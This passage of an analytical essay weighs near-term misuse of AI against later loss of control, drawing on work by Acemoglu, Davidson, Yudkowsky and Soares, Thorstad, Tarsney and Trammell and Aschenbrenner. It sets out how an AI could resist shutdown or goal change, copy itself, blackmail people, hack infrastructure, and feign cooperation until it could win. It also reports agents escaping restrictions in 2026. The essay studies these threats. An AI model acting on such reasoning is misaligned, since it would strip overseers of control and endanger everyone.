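The model gives no dates or probabilities, and its result depends heavily on the assumption that the cost of repression does not rise with automation. Acemoglu and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that a state needs trained forces willing to suppress protests, whatever the scale of the unrest. If AI replaced those forces, that cost might fall further. In the model, the danger grows as machines become more capable, even though they never disobey anyone. The model therefore supports the view that people could become more dangerous as AI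 improves, and gives no reason to think that the danger is greatest today.

### Surveillance and computing power so far

China provides some of the best-documented evidence of a state using AI for political control. *The Party's AI* (2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, finds that the Chinese Communist Party uses large language models and other AI to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. The Human Rights Foundation, which supported the research, highlights its finding that Chinese models censor politically sensitive images as well as text. In *China's censorship and surveillance were already intense. AI is turbocharging those systems*, Yeung reports for CNN that the government also uses AI to predict demonstrations and monitor prisoners' moods.

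A tool that predicts demonstrations could be especially useful to a ruler, because people are more likely to protest if they expect others to join them. Police who knew about a protest in advance could arrest the organisers before anyone saw a crowd. But a government's use of such a tool doesn't show how accurate it is, or how many protests would have happened without it.

The concern extends beyond China. Acemoglu writes in *World must carefully consider AI's purpose* (Arab News) that AI mass surveillance and the use of algorithms to select targets for killing were taboo a few years ago and are now routine.

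Measures of political freedom have worsened, but they don't isolate the effect of AI. Freedom House (2025), an American organisation that monitors democracy, found that internet freedom had deteriorated in 27 countries and improved in 17, the fifteenth yearly decline in a row. Its wider survey of political rights and civil liberties, summarised in *After 20 Years of Global Decline, These Basic Freedoms Have Been Hit Hardest* (2026), found that conditions deteriorated in 54 countries in 2025 and improved in 35. Freedom House attributes this wider decline to coups, crackdowns on protesters and leaders who gathered more power for themselves. Both declines began long before governments had large language models, so those models can't have started them.

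Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2026* (2026) describes repressive governments separating their people from the global internet. This can be a very effective way to control information, and it doesn't require AI. The report covers only 38 countries because the organisation paused coverage of 34 others, so its totals are hard to compare with those of earlier years.

Private companies now own most of the computing power for advanced AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 of the machines that developers use to train and run AI. Companies' share of the computing power in this dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. About 75% of the computing power was in the United States and 15% in China. The hardware alone for the leading machine in March 2025 cost about $7 billion, which very few organisations can afford. These shares are approximate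 because the dataset includes only a minority of the world's AI supercomputers.

A company can have the most powerful AI in the world without controlling a country. It may still have to pay taxes and obey court orders, and the state where its data centres stand can seize them. A government that could not enforce its laws against an AI company, or an army that could not operate without one company's models, would be better evidence of political control than ownership of computers. Concentration of computing power makes both situations easier to imagine, and it limits the number of groups that could use exclusive access to powerful AI to attempt a coup.

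### Who could still resist

Barak thinks democracies could resist a takeover by the rich. If AI took away most people's livelihoods, voters would force the government to respond, so he considers a "permanent underclass" untenable in a country that stays democratic. He is less confident that countries will stay democratic. Courts and legislatures have adopted AI more slowly than the executive, and they may be unable to restrain a government that acts at the speed of AI.

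His solution is to give good AI to the people who watch the government, including courts, journalists and ordinary citizens. An AI inspector could read every document, so officials could not hide wrongdoing among more documents than people could read. The government could also let it see more secrets than any human inspector, because its memory could be erased afterwards. This might work well, as long as the inspector was not secretly loyal to the people it was inspecting. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments check for such loyalties and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

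Rival companies and countries might also stop one group from taking over. In *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, the economist Basu notes that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so when no other country had them. Countries showed restraint after the Soviet Union and others acquired the bomb, and he suggests that AI may follow the same pattern. Acemoglu disagrees. He thinks competition between two companies with highly capable AI could make both more ruthless, and that either company could damage democracy.

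Both sides may be right, but about different dangers. The Soviet bomb deterred an American nuclear attack, but it did not protect people in either country from their own government. Rivals with equally good AI might likewise prevent anyone from ruling the world while each ruled its own territory without opposition.

Wide access to AI would make exclusive control harder, but it would also help criminals and terrorists. Gans objects to Acemoglu's proposal to confine AI to safe uses, partly because it would leave experimentation to a few. Either way, resistance would be much easier before a ruler has replaced the workforce with AI, because after that a general strike would do the government little harm.

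### Human rule compared with AI rule

Davidson (2025) leans toward the view that takeover by a human dictator would be worse than takeover by a misaligned AI, in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note. Most people who fear both outcomes assume the opposite, since a dictator would at least want some people to live.

He starts by comparing a typical AI with a typical person. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, whereas developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour and can watch it much more closely than anyone can watch a person. He therefore expects AI to live up to human moral standards better than most humans do.

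Neither a typical AI nor a typical person would seize power. If an AI did, its training would have failed badly, and Davidson accepts that this is a reason to expect worse values. But he thinks training might fail to make an AI accept correction but still make it fairly kind. A person who seized power would probably be unusually selfish and ruthless, and might enjoy cruelty or want revenge, motives that Davidson thinks are less likely in an AI. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, although a ruler who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

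Davidson gives several reasons why he could be wrong. Future AI may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward results, with relatively little training in kindness. It might then use the world's resources for something of no value to people. But a human ruler might behave better once secure and surrounded by abundance, with nothing left to gain from mistreating anyone.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, who had discussed the question at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, wrote that several people had considered it and concluded that human takeover was probably better on average. Neither side has direct evidence, because nobody has seen what an AI would do with unlimited power. The politeness of current models toward customers is weak evidence, since they may behave differently when nobody can correct them. We do know what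 human dictators have done, and the record is terrible, but nearly all of them left most of their people alive.

Whether people could ever undo the takeover may matter more than the ruler's character. Human dictators grow old and sometimes change their minds, and their heirs and generals fight over the succession. A misaligned AI would not age, and if it had killed everyone, nobody would be left to recover. This makes a human takeover easier to undo, but AI could make human rule last much longer than it has in the past. Machines would not join a palace revolt, and a ruler could order them to obey a chosen heir or enforce the same laws forever. If that worked, the result would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

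A human takeover could also lead to an AI takeover. A ruler who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with weapons, policing and government. The AI would already have replaced the soldiers and officials who might have noticed that it was misaligned and helped to shut it down.

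## The argument that loss of control later is the greater danger

An AI given control of a ruler's army and police would be a danger to the ruler only if it had a reason to disobey. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that a very intelligent system could have such a reason whatever its original goal. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, and that humanity probably wouldn't survive it.

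### From rising capability to permanent loss

The argument has five steps, starting with the assumption that AI will keep improving until it is better than people at planning, science, hacking and persuasion.

The next step in the argument is that developers cannot yet reliably set a system's goals. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains why Yudkowsky and Soares think so. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, rather than from code that engineers write line by line. The weights start out random, and an automatic process adjusts them slightly, over and over, to make good answers more likely. Nobody can look at the weights and predict what the model will do in an unfamiliar situation. Training also rewards only behaviour, so a model could end up with any goal that produces the right behaviour during training.

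Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training with evolution. Early humans who liked sweet food got more energy and were more likely to survive, but their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides no energy. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small difference between what people enjoyed and what was good for them grew large as technology improved. He expects something similar with AI, so he doubts that the helpfulness of today's models will carry over to more capable ones.

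The third step is what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. An agent can do more for its goal while it is running, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because after the change it would no longer pursue the current one. It has a reason to acquire money and computing power too, since they help with nearly any goal. Bostrom adds that great intelligence would not guarantee good goals, because almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on a beach.

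Fourth, a capable enough system could prevent people from correcting it. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it could copy itself, work without rest, pay or blackmail people to act for it, and break into the computers that run power and water supplies. They compare opposing such a system to playing against Stockfish, a chess program that will beat any human, although nobody can predict its exact moves. The comparison is imperfect because chess players start with equal forces, while people would start with nearly all the weapons, factories and power stations.

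Finally, the loss could be permanent, since a system with a reason to protect its goal would also have a reason to make sure that nobody could ever interfere with it. It could do this without hating anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people destroy orangutans' forests because they want the land, though most of them have nothing against orangutans.

The first and fourth steps imply that the danger comes later. An AI system that tries to avoid shutdown is a minor problem while its developers can still switch it off, and becomes catastrophic only when they can't. The third and fifth steps imply that the danger is large, because a system could harm everyone in pursuit of an unrelated goal, and nobody could reverse the result. The second step is already true, so good behaviour today does little to reassure people who hold this view. People could stop every system tested so far, and the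 first one they can't stop may leave no chance to learn from the failure.

This argument has five steps and could fail at any of them. If, for illustration, each step had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. That is far below the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares, but it would still be an enormous risk of human extinction.

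### Whether AI would seek power

Philosophers have focused much of their effort on the third step. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one. The weakest is that power would help many agents achieve their goals. A stronger claim is that many agents would therefore pursue power. The argument for catastrophe depends on a much stronger claim, that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

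So the argument depends on AI having badly wrong goals, and Thorstad doubts that ordinary training failures would produce them. He considers an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. When Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also argues that a model trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge is less likely to make the mistake of an agent that learned in a simple game to collect keys instead of opening chests.

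This is a good reply to the idea that a superintelligence would take its instructions absurdly literally, but it is less convincing as evidence about what a model would do. A model can explain why an action is wrong and still take it during a long task if the action brings it closer to what its training rewarded. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were much more capable than GPT-4o, yet they still went outside their task.

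Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI would tend to seek power. Thorstad examines the best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. In their model an agent moves between a limited number of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*(*s*) is the total reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards if it follows the best plan, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to later rewards, and the average is over all the reward schemes it might have. Power in this sense is an agent's ability to do well whatever its goals are.

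Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options usually give more power, so agents will tend to keep their options open. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with three places where it could stay forever. If we assign four different rewards at random to shutdown and the three places, shutdown gets the highest reward a quarter of the time, so an agent that cares mainly about the long run would choose the room three times out of four.

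Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity. He also shows that developers could easily change the result by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as counting one sheep and then another. By Turner's reasoning, most agents would then choose Dreamland and pose no danger. A clever agent might notice that counting one sheep is much like counting the next. But then we could predict little about its choices from the number of states, and could no longer conclude that it would resist shutdown. The more basic problem is that developers do not pick an AI's goals at random, so to predict how it will behave, we need to know which goals its training tends to produce.

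In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney responds to Thorstad's earlier work, among others, and finds "an element of truth" in the idea of convergence. He counts an option as offering more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of outcomes. When one option clearly offers more power than another, an agent with randomly chosen goals will generally be more likely to choose it. But often neither option clearly offers more. An agent that is happy with almost any outcome wants the power to prevent a few disasters, while one that is hard to please wants the power to bring about a few excellent results, so they may choose differently.

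The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost anything with near certainty. Most agents of this kind would have reason to seek it unless they could expect to do very well without it, or the attempt would require great sacrifices. Tarsney thinks we may learn little from convergence in a world where many people and machines hold power and none can hope to dominate.

Tarsney's result gives a reason for the danger to come late even if AI's goals never change. A system might cooperate with people for years because it had little chance of defeating them, then stop once its chances were good. Until then, people could not tell from its behaviour whether it was truly cooperative or only waiting. He does not claim that real systems will have random goals, and he thinks it unclear whether aligning them will be hard. The critics have shown that the danger does not follow from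 the nature of intelligence alone, but experiments are needed to find out whether it follows from the way companies train AI.

### Losing influence without a fight

People could also lose control without any AI seeking power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because they depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national output goes to pay for labour. People can buy things because employers need their work and pay them for it. People also influence society deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting. But Kulveit and colleagues think the dependence on human work matters more than most of us realise, since we have never lived without it.

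If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply than people, companies and governments stop depending on people. Companies that insist on human managers lose business to those that don't. Students stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take, which makes employers rely on AI even sooner. Governments begin to rely on taxes from AI companies, much as some states rely on oil revenue, and have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them. Nobody plans this outcome, unlike a coup, and each AI system may do exactly what its owner asks.

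In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people may be richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces or what the government does. In the more severe one, people struggle to get food or energy because machines outbid them for land and electricity. The researchers count even a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe, since humanity could no longer choose its own future.

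The obvious remedies can make the problem worse. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would replace lost wages but leave people dependent on a state that no longer needed them. It could restrict AI-made propaganda, but this would give officials more control over what people read. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and building AI delegates to represent people's interests. They accept that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

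Gradual disempowerment is hard to class as either a present or a later danger. It would begin while people were fully in charge, with ordinary decisions to save money or time, and the worst harm might come decades afterwards. There would be no obvious point at which control passed from people to machines. In one of the few dated forecasts, the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, expects most of this kind of danger to fall between 2030 and 2040.

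In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that people would fight back. He argues that accounts of this kind include the pressures that worsen disempowerment but leave out those that would slow it down. Workers, voters and governments respond to what they expect to happen as well as to what has happened. A widespread belief that AI was about to take over could therefore cause upheaval before any takeover, just as a sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will.

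Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance would be difficult because a company or country that held back would fall behind its rivals, and because AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture. This may underestimate how much voters can do while governments still depend on them. But if Jedlička's alternative is right, the worst disruption might come from conflict between people who expect powerful AI, so some of the danger would come while people still control AI.

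### Reasons to doubt that control will slip

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI will spread slowly too, especially where mistakes can kill people, and that society will have time to adapt.

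They also reject the idea that control depends on getting an AI's goals exactly right. Engineers already limit dangerous machines with audits, constant monitoring, automatic cut-offs and rules that give each program only the access it needs. As AI takes over routine work, more people would have jobs supervising it. They doubt that anyone would hand great power to a system that misread its instructions as badly as the paper clip maximiser, because such a system would have failed at many smaller jobs first.

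This account is persuasive for hospitals, banks and airlines, but weaker for the companies that develop AI, because a new model can do a great deal on its developer's own computers long before the rest of the economy adopts it. In 2026, agents got past restrictions at companies that had the expertise to contain them and strong reasons to do so. The point about smaller jobs also assumes that a system would behave the same way when more was at stake, but a system that could tell a test from real use might do every small job well and still misuse greater power.

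In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a November 2025 preprint, El Louadi argued that the catastrophe described by Yudkowsky and Soares requires three things, none of which had appeared. AI had not achieved sustained self-improvement without people, it had not shown strategic awareness of its own, and nobody had seen misalignment that was both lethal and impossible to fix. According to El Louadi, attempts at self-improvement brought modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and human researchers had produced every major advance in design.

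He also argued that progress was getting more expensive. Yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. That comparison proves little, because the best models were already close to the maximum score of 100%, so their gains had to shrink however fast they were improving at other things.

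The events of 2026 have weakened parts of El Louadi's case without overturning it. The coordinated attack on Hugging Face looks like at least the beginnings of strategy, and AI now does far more of the work in AI research than it did when he wrote. But people still stopped the agents, and nobody has shown that AI can keep improving itself unaided, so the conditions have not all been met.

El Louadi says that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make us more sceptical of a catastrophe in the near future. That is true, but perhaps it should make us only slightly more sceptical. Suppose you began by thinking it equally likely that the danger was real but late and that it did not exist. Suppose also that the chance of seeing no clear sign of it by 2025 was 90% if the danger was real and 100% if it was not. Seeing no sign should then reduce your confidence in the danger from 50%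 to about 47%. Anyone who had expected signs by 2020 should lower their confidence much more. El Louadi accepts that data up to 2025 cannot rule out later acceleration.

### Nielsen's point about power

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen assumes for the sake of argument that somebody has built artificial superintelligence (ASI). He thinks that both camps pay too much attention to who is in control, and that the main danger is the power ASI confers, whether people or machines use that power.

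Nielsen also borrows Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that there may be a cheap, easily made technology capable of ending civilisation. Nobody knows of one yet. Nielsen's candidates include mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. They might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. A superintelligence could speed up science enough for somebody to find such a technology in years instead of centuries.

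Making AI obedient would not solve this problem, and developers who trained their own models to refuse dangerous requests could not make everyone else do the same. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made a freely available model much more helpful for producing pandemic viruses. Nielsen also thinks alignment research may increase the danger, because well-behaved AI is easier to sell and the revenue pays for faster progress.

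If Nielsen is right, the greatest danger will come later, as the second camp says, but people may still be in control when it does. He expects that society's habit of fixing problems as they arise will work well in the short term, so people who worry about existential risk will "mostly" seem wrong for a while. But he fears that AI will eventually produce dangerous technology faster than governments can respond.

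Nielsen perhaps goes too far in treating control as secondary. An uncontrolled superintelligence could be dangerous even if no cheap doomsday technology exists, because it could use ordinary factories and weapons. A controlled one could help people detect new diseases, develop vaccines and watch for illegal laboratories. Nielsen calls a version of this reply the sceptic's best. The reply works only if defenders can keep up with attackers, and neither he nor his critics can yet show whether they would.

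### How AI research could bring "later" forward

According to all these arguments, the danger will be greatest when AI becomes much more capable than it is today. That could happen soon if AI speeds up its own development. A company could use its best model to design a better one, then use that one to design the next.

Whether AI keeps speeding up AI research depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose one doubling of capability takes a year, and each doubling makes research twice as fast. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the last, the next will take nine months and the one after that less than seven. If each needs three times as much work, the next will take eighteen months, and progress will slow down even though AI is doing more of the research than before.

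Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that this kind of self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", and called on companies to coordinate the pace of their work. Anthropic reported the same month that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a model can lead a piece of work without deciding what is worth doing.

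Independent evidence is less dramatic. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both sets of results. Help Net Security reported in September that people still had to step in during more than half of the longer tasks that OpenAI's research agents completed successfully.

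The overall pace of progress also looks steady. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, found that the best score on its index of capabilities rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026. If a self-sustaining loop had begun, that rate should be increasing. It may be too early to tell, because most of the change Anthropic reported took place in the last few months of that period. AI could also take over much of the work without speeding up overall progress, if researchers still had to wait for computer chips or for experiments to finish.

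If a self-improvement loop did take hold, people would have less time to misuse powerful AI before it escaped their control. Governments would have less time to respond to gradual disempowerment, and developers would have fewer chances to learn from failures they could still correct. Without such a loop, capability might still rise quickly, but people would probably see more of the warning signs before the danger peaked.

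## Models of how risk changes over time

Slower progress towards superintelligence would give researchers longer to make it safe, but it would also give criminals and dictators more years to misuse weaker AI. Economists and philosophers have modelled this trade-off mathematically, and a modest change to one guessed input sometimes reverses the answer.

### State risk and transition risk

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses the distinction between state risk and transition risk from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State risk builds up for as long as a situation lasts. For example, the chance that a large asteroid will have hit the Earth grows every year. Transition risk, also called step risk, comes all at once when one situation changes to another. McAleese counts the creation of the first superintelligence as a transition risk because it would probably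 either cause a catastrophe or prevent later ones.

Misuse of AI is mostly a state risk, since every year gives attackers another chance. Loss of control can be both a state risk and a transition risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) explains that a model already in use can act against its developers' intentions in any month, so this risk accumulates over time. Training a stronger model carries a transition risk, which depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. Slowing down therefore adds state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged, unless people use the extra time to make the transition safer.

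The hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, can describe both kinds of risk. The probability of surviving until time *t* is

*S*(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ *δ*(*s*) d*s*).

Here *δ*(*s*) is the hazard rate at moment *s*, and the integral, ∫, adds up the hazard from now (time 0) until *t*. The term exp means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. Cumulative risk, the probability of a catastrophe by time *t*, is 1 − *S*(*t*). In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to 0.12, and the cumulative risk is 1 − *e*^−0.12, or about 11%. It is slightly less than 12% because an irreversible catastrophe can happen only once.

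Even a low hazard rate makes long-term survival unlikely if it never falls. At a constant 0.1% a year, the chance of survival halves about every 700 years. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazard rate falls fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using invented figures, that people keep control of AI for six years, with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year. The chance of avoiding catastrophe in all six years is 0.995 to the sixth power, or 97.04%, so the cumulative risk is 2.96%. A single step to superintelligence then carries a 5% chance of catastrophe. That step happens only if there was no catastrophe in the first six years, so it adds 5% of 97.04%, or 4.85%, to the total risk, which is more than the six years of human control add together.

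If people keep control for twelve years instead, the risk in the first period rises to 5.84%. The later step then adds 4.71%, because fewer survivors reach it. More of the danger now lies in the period of human control, even though neither the risk per year nor the danger from superintelligence has increased. At these rates, the two risks are equal if human control lasts a little under ten years, and the first is larger if it lasts longer.

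We can also keep the first period at six years and look for the yearly chance *h* at which the two dangers are equal:

1 − (1 − *h*)⁶ = 0.05 × (1 − *h*)⁶.

This gives (1 − *h*)⁶ = 1/1.05, so *h* is about 0.81%. Two people who agreed about everything else would disagree about which period was more dangerous if one put the yearly chance at 0.7% and the other at 0.9%. Yearly rates derived from forecasts are far too imprecise to distinguish between those two values.

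### Weighting by severity

The calculation treats every catastrophe as equally bad. Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* retells the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. After the first war, survivors could rebuild civilisation, and probably would. The second war is about 1% worse if we count only deaths, but far worse if we also count everything humanity might have gone on to do. How much weight to give that lost future is a moral question, but we can do the calculation with any weight.

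In the twelve-year version, the early catastrophe was about a quarter more likely than the later one. But the early catastrophe might be an attack that kills a tenth of humanity, while the later one kills everyone. The survivors of the attack would presumably still build superintelligence, so the chance of the later catastrophe returns to 5%. The expected loss in the first period is then 5.84% of a tenth, or about 0.6% of humanity, which is less than an eighth of the roughly 5% expected in the later step. The attack would have to kill more than four in five people for the two expected losses to be equal.

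Other assumptions favour the opposite answer. If the early danger is a permanent dictatorship, it deserves the same weight as a machine takeover, since both would be existential catastrophes, and the original figures of 5.84% and 4.71% would stand. A machine takeover might also leave people alive, and counting deaths would then leave out most of the loss.

### Growing rich enough to be safe

In these calculations, people simply wait for superintelligence to arrive. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) instead study how the speed of technological progress affects total risk. They conclude that faster progress usually lowers it.

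They begin with pure state risk, where the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. The cumulative hazard, which is the area under the graph, can then be written as

∫ *δ*(*A*) / *Ȧ* d*A*,

where *A* is the level of technology and *Ȧ* is how fast it is rising. Dividing by the speed gives the time that the world spends at each level. For example, if technology takes twenty years to pass through a stage with a 0.5% yearly chance of catastrophe, the cumulative risk of that stage is about 9.5%. If it takes ten years, the risk is about 4.9%. Faster progress may raise the danger this year by bringing on the risky stage sooner, but the world also leaves that stage sooner.

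Stopping altogether would be fatal in this model, because the hazard rate would stay above zero forever. The hazard rate was perhaps much lower in 1924, but returning to that year's technology would largely mean living through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again. If people repeated that century often enough, a catastrophe would presumably become inevitable.

The argument assumes that advanced technology is eventually safe. To explain why it might be, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a government that can give up some consumption in exchange for safety. The hazard rate becomes

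*δ* = *k* × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*.

The constant *k* sets the overall level of risk, and *A* is now also the most that society could consume. Society consumes a fraction *x* of that and gives up the rest for safety, either because the government bans risky products or because it pays for services such as early detection of pandemics. A larger *α* means that risk rises faster with technology, and a larger *β* means that sacrifices for safety reduce risk more.

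In this model, a poor society spends nothing on safety because its people need other goods more, and the hazard rate rises as technology advances. As people get richer, each additional purchase matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the government starts to restrict dangerous technology and the hazard rate then falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some had earlier applied it to pollution.

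Risk falls fast enough to make long-term survival possible only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly as people consume more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner measure this decline with a number, *γ*, which must be greater than 1. If a second car is almost as welcome as the first, people keep choosing consumption over safety, and a catastrophe eventually happens.

The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Its hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today and begins to fall about 25 years from now. The simulated chance of survival from today onwards is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points. Some of these values were chosen to make the curve easy to see, so the simulation is not a forecast of risk from AI.

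Most of the danger can come after the hazard rate peaks, even if the peak is early. In this hypothetical example, the peak is only decades away, but roughly nine-tenths of the cumulative hazard still to come lies after it. This is because the hazard rate rises by 2% a year before the peak but falls by only about 0.4% a year in the long run.

### Where faster progress stops helping

The case for faster progress is much weaker for transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model transition risk by multiplying the hazard rate by *Ȧ*^*ζ*, where *Ȧ* is the speed of technological progress and *ζ* measures how strongly the hazard rises with that speed. If progress doubles in speed, the yearly hazard is 2^*ζ* times as high, but the world spends half as long at each level of technology. If the government's policy stays the same, the cumulative hazard from a given stretch of progress is therefore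 multiplied by 2^(*ζ* − 1).

When *ζ* is 1, the two effects cancel out. Each new technology is then like a ball drawn from an urn that contains a few deadly ones, and drawing the same balls sooner doesn't change how many are deadly. When *ζ* is 2, doubling the speed doubles the cumulative hazard. Faster progress lowers the cumulative hazard only when *ζ* is below 1. If new technology is the only source of risk, a complete halt is the safest choice because it prevents any new technology from being developed.

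For AI, a value above 1 seems quite possible. Companies in a hurry may test each model less thoroughly, and they have less time to learn from one model's failures before training the next. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that speed is safer under a wider range of conditions when a government responds well to risk. But they accept that their model exaggerates this effect, because it assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases can do that, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

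Their result for state risk also requires all technologies to speed up together. If AI capabilities advanced faster while defences against AI improved at their usual pace, the total risk could rise. In one of their examples, protection improves only as time passes, and faster technological progress reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero.

In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say the risk-minimising growth rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Growth could still be too fast. In the 2024 model, faster growth lowers risk partly by bringing strict regulation sooner, so the result is not an argument against regulation.

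### Whether the time of perils will end

Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that their curve could explain the "time of perils", the idea that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, after which risk will be very low. Carl Sagan, Parfit and the philosopher Toby Ord have described versions of it. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, objects that the arguments for this idea are too weak, at least when they do not appeal to AI.

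In a comment on the debate, Thorstad wrote that the hypothesis requires existential risk to have risen recently, to drop soon to almost nothing, and then to stay there forever. Few quantities in nature behave like this. He thinks that without some reason to expect the drop, most people should give the hypothesis a probability of less than one in a million.

One suggested reason for risk to fall is that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a later paper by Thorstad reports that nobody had made this argument precise, and that he tried two precise versions and found neither compelling. He thinks the Kuznets curve is a better argument. But he objected that in Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model, existential risk comes from consumption, while the worst risks probably come from technology. For example, people could learn to make deadlier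 viruses even if consumption stopped growing.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their 2024 model withstands this criticism. In that model, better technology makes the world more dangerous unless society gives up a larger share of what it could consume. But the later fall in risk still depends on the assumption that *β* is greater than *α*, which means that a society could always make itself safer by holding consumption steady and spending all its new wealth on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if this were false, civilisation would be doomed however fast it grew. That may be a good reason to act as though the assumption is true, but it isn't evidence for it.

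One commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's early work, argued that fear of being conquered can also drive a country to spend on dangerous technology, however rich it is. The race to build AI looks more like this case than like a poor society choosing consumption over safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their result.

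Superintelligence might end the time of perils, for instance by stopping anyone from releasing a deadly virus. McAleese assumes an aligned superintelligence would eliminate all further risk, which is close to what Mo Gawdat hopes for. If it only reduced the risk, the remaining risk could still add up. Suppose that in the six-year example, survivors of the step to superintelligence faced a 0.05% chance of catastrophe each year, a tenth of the earlier rate. Over the next thousand years, this would add about 36 percentage points to the total risk, far more than the period of human control and the step combined.

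### When to launch a superintelligence

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) briefly describes a simple model, published by Binder in 2021, of when to launch a superintelligence that would remove most other dangers. Each year of delay exposes humanity to the background hazard *δ* from those other dangers, including misuse of weaker AI, but also gives researchers another year to reduce *q*, the chance that the launch causes a catastrophe.

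The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is *S*(*t*) × (1 − *q*). It is worth waiting as long as 1 − *q*, the chance of a safe launch, is growing by a larger proportion each year than *δ*. The best time to launch is when the two are equal. If *q* falls at a steady proportional rate *r*, this happens when

*q* = *δ* / (*r* + *δ*).

For example, if safety research cuts *q* by 10% a year (so *r* is about 0.105) and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, humanity should wait to launch until the risk of doing so falls to about 0.9%. If misuse raised the background hazard to 1% a year, humanity should launch once the risk falls to about 9%. So a higher risk while people control AI can be a reason to accept a higher risk from superintelligence.

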